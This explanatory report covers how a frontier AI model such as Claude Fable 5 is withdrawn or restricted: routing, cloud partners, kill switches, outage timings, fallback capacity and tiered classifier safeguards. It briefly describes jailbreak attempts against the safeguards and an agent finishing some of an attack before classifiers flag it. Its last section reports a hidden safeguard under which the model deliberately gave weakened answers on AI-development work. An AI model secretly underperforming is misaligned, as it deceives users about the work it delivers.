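# Withdrawing a deployed frontier AI model within hours, and why access is hard to restrict by location or citizenship

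## How a frontier model reaches its users, and what withdrawing it means

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable computers can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves. They run each model on computers that they or a partner control, and users send it text over the internet and get text back. The company can therefore end everyone's access quickly. Ending access for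 only some people is much harder, starting with the route each request takes and the number of firms it passes through.

### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a phone app that uses Claude Fable 5, the app sends the question to Anthropic's API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model. The request also includes the earlier messages in the conversation and the name of the model.

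The bundle includes a credential. In Anthropic's own app, this is the user's signed-in account. In another company's software, it is usually an API key, a long secret string that identifies the paying customer. Either credential identifies the account that sent the request, but not the person using it. A gateway, the server at the entrance to the service, checks the credential, counts the request against the account's limits and reads the model name. A request that names a retired model fails, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

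Next, the system chooses which machines will handle the request, a step called routing. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip (Amazon's, NVIDIA's and Google's), and its models are too large for any single chip, so engineers split each one across tens of chips or more. Users don't notice any of this unless something goes wrong. In August 2025, a bug sent some requests for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer conversations. The bug affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong servers, later ones probably would too.

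Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that work alongside the main model, checking requests and answers and blocking the ones they flag as dangerous. On the Fable models, they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A classifier can stop a request before the model starts answering or partway through an answer. The request may then pass to a less capable fallback model, which answers instead. Anthropic's apps do this by default, but developers who use the API have to turn it on. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which matters for withdrawal. If the requested model is overloaded or its server breaks down, the customer gets the error.

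When nothing blocks the request, the machines that hold the weights calculate a probability for each possible next word, pick a word, and repeat. The words travel back to the phone with the name of the model that produced them.

A company can restrict access at any point in this chain by closing accounts, rejecting requests that name the model, tightening a classifier or taking the machines out of service. Only closing accounts can block some people and not others, and its accuracy depends on the account records.

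### Who controls each route

Anthropic's own apps are the simplest case. They include Claude on the web, on phones and on desktop computers, and the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic signs up the users and runs the model, so it can act at any point between the two by itself. With the API, Anthropic still issues the keys and runs the machines, but the customer's company signs up the people who use its product, so Anthropic ordinarily knows the customer but not those users.

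Many businesses buy access through a cloud company instead, which may or may not run the model itself. When Fable 5 launched, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, announced both arrangements on the same day. On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon handles the login and the bill while Anthropic runs the model, according to AWS, possibly on computers outside Amazon's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the whole service, including the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock keeps a separate deployment account for each model maker in each region, copies the maker's software into it, and gives the maker no access to the account, its logs or customers' prompts.

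Anthropic therefore cannot switch off a model on Bedrock itself and has to ask AWS to do it. It made such a request in June, according to AWS's notice in Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Google Cloud sells Claude under both arrangements, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Anthropic lists Microsoft's Foundry service among the platforms that Anthropic operates itself.

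Users can also reach Claude models through other firms' products. GitHub, the software-hosting company that Microsoft owns, offers them in its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) listed ten places where Copilot users could pick Fable 5, including its website, its phone app and several code editors made by other companies. GitHub gets its Claude models from Amazon, Anthropic and Google, and runs requests and answers through its own filters. Fable 5 was off by default for business customers, so their administrators had to switch it on. A programmer at a large firm could therefore lose the model through a decision by Anthropic, a cloud host, GitHub or the firm's own administrator.

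Some intermediaries do little more than forward requests. Netlify, a web-hosting company, runs such a gateway. On June 13 it warned that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to a copy of its notice on Pingoru's outage-tracking page, *AI Gateway* (2026). Software that requests an unavailable model gets an error unless its developers have programmed a substitute.

Agents are the newest route and the most awkward to interrupt. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or searching the web, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model for the next step. Developers can build the loop themselves on the API or let Anthropic run it, as Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes. Managed sessions run for hours and keep their progress through disconnections, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed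 Agents*. At the launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic described a genomics project in which the model worked largely by itself for over a week.

Control over an agent can be split between whoever runs the model and whoever runs the loop. Each step needs a new answer from the model, so the model's operator can stop the loop from going further. The loop's operator decides what to do with the unfinished job, including any files it has changed and any other programs it has started.

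### Five actions that look alike in the news

Phrases such as "shut down" can refer to at least five different actions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a suspension that ended within three weeks. The Decoder, a technology news site, was describing retirement, which companies plan months ahead, when it wrote that companies usually shut older models down entirely.

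| Action | What happens | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting | The model stays in service with different safeguards or limits | Yes, by restoring the old setting |
| Rolling back a version | An earlier version of the model, or of the software around it, replaces the current one | Yes, by releasing the newer version again |
| Suspending access | Users lose the model, with no permanent end planned | Yes, by reopening access |
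| Retiring a model | Users lose the model on a date announced in advance | Yes, as long as the company has the weights and spare machines to run them |
| Deleting the weights | Nobody can run the model again, provided every copy is gone | No |

Changing a model's settings can have drastic effects. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but different safeguards make one a product for the general public and the other a product for a small group of approved users. A change can also reach users at different times, depending on how they access the model. When Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on August 6, 2026, the new version reached the company's own apps and platform first, with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "to follow", according to Anthropic's help page.

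Rollbacks usually repair something that has just gone wrong. In late August 2025, Anthropic released a faulty configuration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and engineers reversed it on September 2. OpenAI's better-known rollback that year dealt with sycophancy in ChatGPT, a tendency to flatter and agree (Willison, 2025). Users kept a working product throughout in both cases, so reporting a rollback as a shutdown is misleading.

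A "deprecated" Claude model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it and has named a replacement. Once the model is "retired", it is no longer available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, for example, it told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and the same model can retire earlier or later there.

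In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number, but it wants to be able to bring old ones back. Deleting the weights would make that impossible, because retraining on the same data would produce a similar model, not the same one. To delete a model completely, Anthropic would also have to ensure that every copy was erased, including those that cloud partners hold.

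In the table, "undo" means restoring access to the model. It does not recover the time customers lost because they rewrote software for another model during a suspension or because their agent stopped in the middle of a job.

### Hosted models and published weights

All of this assumes that the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. Users of a hosted model receive only its outputs, so they have nothing to run once those computers stop serving it.

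Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Copilot offers one, Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GitHub and Microsoft run it on their own US-based infrastructure, and customers' prompts never go to Moonshot, according to GitHub. If Moonshot closed its service, Copilot's copy would still work. GitHub could withdraw Kimi from Copilot, but that wouldn't affect the copies on other people's machines.

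Even a single organization can struggle to enforce a ban on a published model among its own staff. AWS tells administrators how to block DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model, in Amazon's managed services, but warns that these controls do not cover DeepSeek models that staff import themselves or run directly on rented machines. A developer that regrets publishing a model can take down the download page and stop issuing updates, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also cannot recall a hosted model's weights if someone steals them.

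### Location, residence and citizenship

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order restricted access by citizenship, which much of the public discussion of restricting AI does not distinguish from where a person lives or where their device is.

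A user's location, residence and citizenship can all differ, as they do for a French engineer who lives in Boston and opens a laptop in a Tokyo hotel. A service that blocked access from Japan would shut the engineer out during the trip. A service open to all US residents would let the engineer in. The June order barred the engineer everywhere. The block on Japan would also shut out an American colleague on the same hotel network, but the June order would not.

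Services have different evidence for a user's location, residence and citizenship. A company can estimate where a device is from the internet address attached to each request, though a VPN (an intermediate server that passes traffic along) can make the traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Residence leaves indirect traces, such as a billing address. Ordinary traffic contains no dependable evidence of citizenship, so a user has to produce a document and somebody has to check it. After the order, Greenberg Traurig, a US law firm, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for verifying citizenship.

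On Claude Platform on AWS, a customer can have a request processed on machines in a chosen part of the world, a feature that AWS offers for data residency. This controls where the model runs but doesn't restrict where the person reading the answer can be.

The many routes to a model make each of these facts harder to establish. Anthropic can ask questions of someone who signs in to its own app. But a programmer who uses Copilot at work may have a GitHub account through an employer, and the model may run inside an Amazon account that Anthropic cannot access. The employer probably knows the programmer's citizenship, but of these companies it has the least control over shutting off the model.

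### Where the evidence comes from

Engineering manuals and outage reports explain how companies stop a running system and how long that takes, but the manuals mostly describe how the system was meant to work, and the reports mostly cover failures that companies chose to publish. Company safety plans and laws set out what developers have promised or must do, but don't show whether they could do it outside working hours. Reports of past withdrawals give actual dates and times, though only for a few cases that differ considerably from one another.

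Evidence on restricting access by location comes from network researchers, who test location estimates against devices whose true position they know, and from observers who recorded what users did after AI services blocked their countries. Those observations were not controlled experiments. Evidence on restricting access by citizenship comes from identity documents, the government records behind them, and the performance of the firms that check them. Most of those firms built their systems to confirm that a customer is a real, specific person, which someone can prove without proving their nationality.

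## The switches that stop a model and how fast each one works

Companies that run large online services can already turn parts of them off quickly, and a company withdrawing a model would use many of the same controls. Outage reports are the best public evidence of how fast these controls work. Most describe accidents, but taking a model offline by mistake involves much of the same infrastructure as withdrawing it on purpose.

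### Eight controls, from fastest to slowest

The table lists the controls roughly in order of how soon each takes effect after someone decides to use it. The order is an engineering estimate and depends on what a company has prepared.

| Control | What it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the model's name at the gateway | New requests for the model | Answers in progress, batch jobs accepted earlier, copies that partners run |
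| Turning off a feature flag | Access through software that reads the flag | Older apps and any route that ignores the flag |
| Changing the system prompt | Some kinds of behavior in new answers | The model itself, for everyone |
| Tightening a safety classifier | The kinds of request and answer it covers | All other uses, and any model without the classifier |
| Redirecting to a fallback model | The withdrawn model's part in those requests | Users' sessions and agents, on a different model |
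| Revoking keys | Every new request from particular customers | Everyone else's access |
| Asking cloud partners to act | Access on the platforms they run | The model on those platforms, until the partner acts |
| Unloading the weights | All answers from those machines | Copies elsewhere, including private installations |

The gateway already reads the model's name on every request, so blocking a model takes little more than adding its name to a list. Anthropic does this with retired models, returning the web's standard "not found" error. Resellers can do the same. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes how one forwarding service returned an error for requests for the model and excluded it from automatic routing.

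However, the gateway checks requests only as they arrive, so an answer the model has already started will normally finish. An agent stops at its next step, possibly with only half of its files changed.

Batch jobs can last much longer. A batch is a large set of requests that a customer submits together for later processing. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch. Most batches finish within an hour, but a slow one can run for up to 24 hours before it expires, according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* also gives 24 hours. If a company checks the model's name only when the customer submits the batch, a withdrawn model could go on answering for most of a day. Cancelling the batch helps, but requests that the system cannot interrupt may still finish, according to Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch*.

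A feature flag is a setting that turns a function on or off without new software. It can remove a model from an app's menu, but anyone who knows the model's name can still send a request, so the gateway must also refuse requests for that model. Apps also keep temporary copies of settings, called caches. GitHub (2026) reports that a faulty change removed many models from Copilot's list on May 26, 2026. Engineers had reversed it by 15:34 UTC, but some users had to wait until 16:35 for their cached lists to expire. A flag that hides a model could take just as long to reach everyone.

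The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation. Changing it can make the model less likely to discuss a topic, starting with the next request. But the model stays available, a jailbreak may get past the new instructions, and developers who use the API generally write their own system prompts. Classifiers that decline requests are harder to evade when tightened, but not every model has them. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 launched with such classifiers and Mythos 5 launched without them, so tightening them would not have affected Mythos 5. Customers may also be slow to notice the change, because Anthropic returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, which monitoring tools that count errors don't detect.

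Redirecting requests keeps customers' software working if the replacement model accepts the same requests. Databricks, a data company that resells access to models, says it sometimes redirects a retired model's traffic for a few weeks, but only to a model that has the same price and works with customers' existing software. A company that withdraws a model by name would need a redirect like this, because Anthropic's automatic fallback responds only to classifier refusals and doesn't work for batches. An agent partway through a job would continue with a different model, which may handle the rest differently.

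Revoking keys is a poor way to withdraw one model. It cuts a customer off from every model the key covers, and if the customer is a reseller, it cuts off all of the reseller's users. It can also generate extra traffic. When a fault on June 10, 2026, made GitHub reject about 9% of API requests as if the users had logged out, many apps repeatedly tried to log in again (GitHub, 2026).

Partners matter most when they run the model themselves, as AWS does on Bedrock. Anthropic's request to AWS in June 2026 covered "all users in all regions", according to the copy of AWS's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The models on Bedrock could keep answering until AWS acted. GitLab, a platform for software developers, only passed requests on, so its delay in removing Fable 5 didn't keep the model in service. Its chat assistant still offered Fable 5 after the suspension, and everyone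 who picked it got an error until GitLab released a fix that removed the option, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026).

Unloading the weights means clearing them from the memory of the machines that run the model. Engineers can let answers in progress finish first or cut them off. Once the weights are cleared, a mistake at the gateway can't let a request through to the model. The company still has the weights in storage, so it can reload them, though that takes longer than changing a setting. None of the eight controls works on a private installation, where a customer runs a copy on its own hardware, unless the customer cooperates or the developer built in a license that expires.

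### Adding up the time

The time it takes to withdraw a model is a sum:

*time to withdrawal = detection + decision + propagation + partner action + draining*

Detection is the time until the company learns it has a reason to act. Decision is the time from then until the order to proceed, including finding the cause of a problem and, in a case like June 2026, having lawyers read a government directive. Propagation is the time the change takes to reach every machine. Partner action is the time a cloud company takes to read the request, confirm it is genuine and change its own systems. Draining is the time work already under way takes to finish or stop.

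The time needed to shut down each route to the model is the sum of its stages, and the withdrawal is complete when the slowest route shuts down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that detection takes 10 minutes, the decision 60, propagation 5 and draining 10. The company's own API stops serving the model after 85 minutes. If a cloud partner needs another 90 minutes, the model stays available there for almost three hours. Making the company's own propagation instantaneous would save five minutes.

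On December 5, 2025, a faulty change caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached the whole network by 09:12 (Cloudflare, 2025). The change and its reversal each took about a minute to spread. Staff spent the 21 minutes between declaring the incident and reversing the change working out what was wrong and what to do about it.

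Changes spread more slowly through other systems. According to GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot next edit suggestions* (2026), a bad setting removed one of Copilot's code-suggestion features on June 17, 2026, and the feature took 19 minutes to recover fully after engineers deployed the correction. Jobs that are already running can take even longer to clear. On June 4, Copilot's code reviews began failing, and many of the failed jobs kept running until they timed out. The failure rate was back to normal by 18:55 UTC, but the last stuck jobs didn't clear until 19:59. GitHub then planned shorter time limits and ways to make broken jobs fail sooner.

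Software can shorten detection with better alerts, propagation with a faster channel, and draining with time limits and cancellation. It does much less to speed up decisions, which depend on who is awake, who has authority, and whether they agreed in advance on what would justify a withdrawal. Software could also speed up partner action by letting the developer trigger the removal directly, but both companies would have to agree to that beforehand.

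### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google's worst outage of 2025 tested a kill switch that engineers had prepared in advance. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the outage to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's limits.

On May 29, Google added a new kind of check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The code contained a bug, but nothing triggered it during the release because no policy yet used the new check. The engineers had included a "red button" that could turn the new code off. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

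Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Engineers had to restart them slowly, and the region us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

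Downstream customers waited longer. Copilot had no access to Google's Gemini models and reduced access to Claude models for 3 hours and 12 minutes, according to GitHub (2025).

The 40 minutes is the more useful figure for withdrawing a model. The switch was already written, but engineers still spent about 15 minutes preparing it and about 15 more rolling it out. The 2 hours and 40 minutes is how long an overloaded system took to recover, and a company that only wanted to turn something off wouldn't have to wait for that. Recovery time would matter for a fallback model, though, and for putting the withdrawn model back into service.

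Google published its account within two days. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Lorin Hochstein (2025), a software engineer who writes about outages, doubted that a company can learn much about an incident that quickly. He also wondered why the new code had a red button but no feature flag, since engineers usually build such a button out of flags. Google's report doesn't explain how the button worked, so the 15-minute rollout time may not apply to other companies' switches.

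### GitHub Copilot, June 17, 2026

Five days after the US government's order, GitHub accidentally withdrew most of Copilot's frontier models in all regions with a single configuration change. The new configuration had failed validation in GitHub's production system. Some users no longer saw the models in the menu, and others could still select them but got a "model not available" error.

The models were unavailable from about 03:35 to 04:44 UTC, or 69 minutes, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). GitHub's monthly report says the incident started at 03:50 and lasted 54 minutes. The status page shows that GitHub opened its investigation at 03:50, so the 15-minute difference may be the time it took to notice the problem. By 04:26 engineers had restored the old configuration, and the models came back automatically as the service reloaded it. Customers could use the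 other models throughout.

The incident shows that a company can remove many models everywhere with one change and restore them about as easily. GitHub's change did not touch the machines running the models, which belonged to several companies, so we can't learn anything about those machines from it. The incident also disrupted users less than a real emergency would, because it happened at a quiet time of day.

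### Why gradual rollout slows an emergency stop

Engineers normally release a change to a small group of machines and watch for trouble before moving on to the next group, so that a bad change affects only a few customers. A company that releases a change to 10 regions in turn and watches each one for 30 minutes needs four and a half hours to reach the last region. That pace is fine for a new feature, but if a model has to be withdrawn within an hour, most regions will still be serving it at the deadline.

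The automatic checks can also reverse a deliberate withdrawal, because they look for a rise in errors and undo the change that seems to have caused it. Withdrawing a model increases errors because every request for it then fails. After the June 17 incident, GitHub said it would roll out configuration changes gradually, set alerts for sudden drops in the number of available models, and automatically reverse any change that triggered an alert. Those measures would have limited the accident, but they could also undo a deliberate withdrawal of several models unless engineers can mark it as intended.

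Other companies are slowing their rollouts in the same way. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare built a system that releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them if the network's health worsens. Google promised to copy data between regions incrementally, even when business needs call for having it everywhere at once.

The usual solution is a separate fast channel for emergencies, but such a channel can also spread a small mistake worldwide. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers turned off an internal testing tool through a channel that reached every server within seconds. A fast channel is safer if it can do only one thing, such as blocking requests to a named model, and if engineers have tested that function thoroughly.

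### Designing the switch

A gateway that checks requests against a list of permitted models will sometimes be unable to read the list. It can then "fail open" and let requests through, or "fail closed" and refuse them. Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale" where it can, using the last settings that worked, and Google promised that Service Control would fail open. Both choices keep customers online during ordinary faults, but they are hazardous when a model is withdrawn, because a machine that lost contact just before the withdrawal would keep serving the model.

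Failing closed can also block models that should have stayed available. On August 10, 2026, Copilot's systems couldn't read a new version of the model data and fell back to a short default list. For about an hour, some users had as few as one model to choose from, according to GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot for access to some models* (2026).

A company could require only the machines that run its riskiest model to hold a permit that expires after a few minutes and that a central system renews automatically. To withdraw the model, staff would stop the renewals, and each machine would stop when its permit expired, even if it had lost contact with the central system. But a failure of the permit system would also withdraw the model.

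The company also has to decide who may use the switch. GitHub now requires two people to confirm certain changes to its live systems, including those engineers make through commands in a chat program. A second person catches mistakes and makes sabotage harder, but may take a while to reach at night. Cloudflare used to limit its emergency access routes to a handful of people, and widened the group after finding that more engineers needed them during an outage. A sensible compromise is to let one person stop a model and require two to restart it, if the company thinks a needless outage would do less harm than restoring a dangerous model too early.

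A shutdown switch works only if the people operating it can reach it. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed monitoring software that overwhelmed its control plane, which engineers use to send instructions to its machines. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16. They could remove the software only through the control plane, but they were locked out of it. They recovered the first group of machines at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024).

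Afterwards OpenAI said it would build an emergency way into the control plane. It also planned to make the machines that run its models less dependent on the control plane, so that ChatGPT could keep running through a similar failure. But models could then go on answering while engineers were unable to reach them by the normal route, and engineers would need the emergency route to withdraw them.

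Logins and public notices can also depend on the systems that fail. Cloudflare's staff log in to internal tools through Cloudflare's own products, so a large outage could lock them out. The company has built backup logins for 18 important services. Google posted its first public notice of its June 2025 outage about an hour late because the outage had taken down the page it uses to post notices.

Staff also need to rehearse using the switches. The control that set off Cloudflare's December outage was a kill switch. Staff had used it several times before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had applied it to the type of rule involved this time. Doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, and sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors. In April 2026, Cloudflare drilled its emergency procedures with more than 200 people.

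Customers can also rehearse a shutdown. Before closing GitHub Models, a service for trying out AI models, on July 30, 2026, GitHub scheduled two "brownouts", short periods when requests would fail, for July 16 and 23. These gave developers who had forgotten that their software relied on the service a chance to find out while GitHub could still turn it back on.

### When the fallback model fills up

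Most people who lose access to a model will try another one, and the company may switch them automatically. The second model can serve them only if it has enough spare capacity. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company withdraws Model A and redirects its users to Model B. Model B's machines can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 750, which leaves room for 250 more. Model B therefore overloads if Model A was receiving more than 250 requests a second, a third of Model B's normal traffic.

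| Requests per second from Model A | Model B's load | Share of all requests rejected, if the company sheds load | Wait for an answer to begin after 10 minutes, if it queues them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | None | Short |
| 200 | 95% | None | Short, but growing at busy moments |
| 300 | 105% | 5% | 30 seconds |
| 400 | 115% | 13% | 90 seconds |

Shedding load means rejecting excess requests immediately. With 400 requests a second coming from Model A, Model B receives 1,150 a second and has to reject 150. If the company spreads the rejections evenly, 13% of everyone's requests fail. If it protects Model B's existing users, only the users coming from Model A are affected, and 37.5% of their requests fail.

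Queuing makes people wait instead, which can smooth out a short burst of requests but can't fix a shortage that lasts for hours. The queue grows by 150 requests every second, so after 10 minutes it holds 90,000, and a new arrival waits 90 seconds. If apps give up after 60 seconds, the wait reaches that limit in less than seven minutes. From then on, the machines process requests that users have already abandoned, unless the system discards them.

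Retries make either approach worse. If every app whose request fails tries again a second later, Model B receives 1,300 requests in the next second instead of 1,150. The standard remedy is to make software wait a random and increasing time before each retry. Service Control had no such mechanism in June 2025, so its restarts overloaded the database.

The company can also free up capacity by pausing batch jobs. If these make up 200 of Model B's usual 750 requests, pausing them brings the load down to 95%, and customers who were promised results within 24 hours may not notice. GitHub has been testing a similar idea on its databases, dropping the least important queries first when the system is under stress, though so far on only 5% of its live traffic.

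The lasting solution is to run Model B on more machines, and withdrawing Model A frees some. Engineers can replace Model A's weights on those machines with Model B's, but the company then can't bring Model A back as quickly. If it expects to restore Model A within days, it may prefer to leave some of the machines idle and accept more rejected requests.

Requests range from a short question to a long step in an agent's work, so counting them understates the load if Model A's users gave it the harder jobs. Anthropic warns developers to plan for the fallback model being overloaded, because the API then returns the original refusal without attempting the fallback.

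This problem may have occurred in June 2026. A little over an hour after Anthropic posted its notice suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a rise in errors on Opus 4.8 that lasted 12 minutes, according to *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) from the outage-tracking site IsDown. Users moving over from the suspended models might have caused the errors, but the error report gave no cause, and other Claude models had had similar errors in the days before the suspension.

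## Separate tiers that let one model be removed while others stay

A fallback model helps only if the problem that took down the first model hasn't taken down the fallback too. AI companies make a working fallback more likely by dividing their products into tiers, each with its own safeguards and permitted users, so that they can remove one tier and leave the rest running. Most of the public evidence on these designs comes from the companies' own launch posts and safety documents.

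### Three ways to separate tiers

The cleanest separation is between models with different weights. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* describes the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna, Terra and Sol, as roughly "good," "better," and "best." OpenAI could remove Sol and keep the other two available. A flaw that training introduced in Sol might not exist in Luna, although models from one company often share training data and methods.

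A company can instead put different safeguards around one set of weights, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each version has its own name, so the gateway can block requests for one and still accept requests for the other.

The company can also offer one model to different groups of vetted users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals access to models with fewer blocks. In October 2026, Anthropic reorganized the program into three levels called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Anthropic can end a group's access by changing the list of approved accounts.

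| What differs between tiers | Example | How to remove one tier | What can still affect every tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | Refuse the model's name and unload its weights | An order that covers the whole family, or a fault in a common system such as the gateway |
| The safeguards | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Refuse one of the two names | A fault in the weights, or theft of them |
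| The approved users | The levels of the Cyber Verification Program | Take the group off the approved list | A fault in the model, or in the system that checks the list |

Companies combine these methods. Anthropic planned to give security partners Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and to give some biology researchers the same model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The same weights would have served three groups under different rules.

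### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organizations that defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. It delayed a general release until it had safeguards it considered strong enough. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners.

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. The cybersecurity classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A probe that reads the model's internal calculations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

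At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. On the blocked subjects, Fable 5 was therefore about as capable as Opus 4.8, which was far less capable than Mythos 5. In an Anthropic test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

Another test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit them, but only after an average of 27 turns. An agent could therefore do some of the work before the classifier flagged the attempt.

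People trying to get past the safeguards are a harder test. Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for breaking them, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. By June 12, three days after launch, the US government had learned of a narrower bypass.

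### The safety margin and what it costs

Many requests about computer security could come from either an attacker or a defender. Fable 5's classifiers block these ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", so a request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe.

The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only behavior that is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

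A margin can block many harmless requests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. At one setting, the classifier blocks 95 of them, along with 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. At a stricter setting, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones, or about 40,000. The stricter setting therefore blocks four more harmful requests and about 30,000 more harmless ones, or about 7,500 for each additional harmful request. That would be too many if the four requests were for spam emails, but perhaps acceptable if they were for attacks on hospitals.

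Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes the safeguards less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users, and a novelist might never notice them. A biologist would trigger them constantly, because Fable 5 initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad.

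*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in independent testing on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Its combined score was 22.0%. If that is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, about three times the upper limit on the share of sessions diverted in Anthropic's launch figure. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference in scores.

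Anthropic has since moved the margin in both directions. Before Fable 5 returned from its June suspension, it added a classifier that blocked the reported bypass but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. By the release of Fable 5.1, they flagged harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than at Fable 5's launch, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Claude Code users could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

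Part of that 60% came from a change in what Anthropic permits. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not, but it is still not allowed to write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

### Changing a safeguard while the model stays in service

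Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that was hidden from users. When the model detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

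AI researchers began objecting within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage". Critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or refuse openly. On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. By June 11, the system card described a safeguard that sends these requests to an Opus model, as the other classifiers do.

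Anthropic therefore took about a day to reverse its decision and at most about another day to describe the new behavior in the system card. Nobody lost access to Fable 5 in the meantime.

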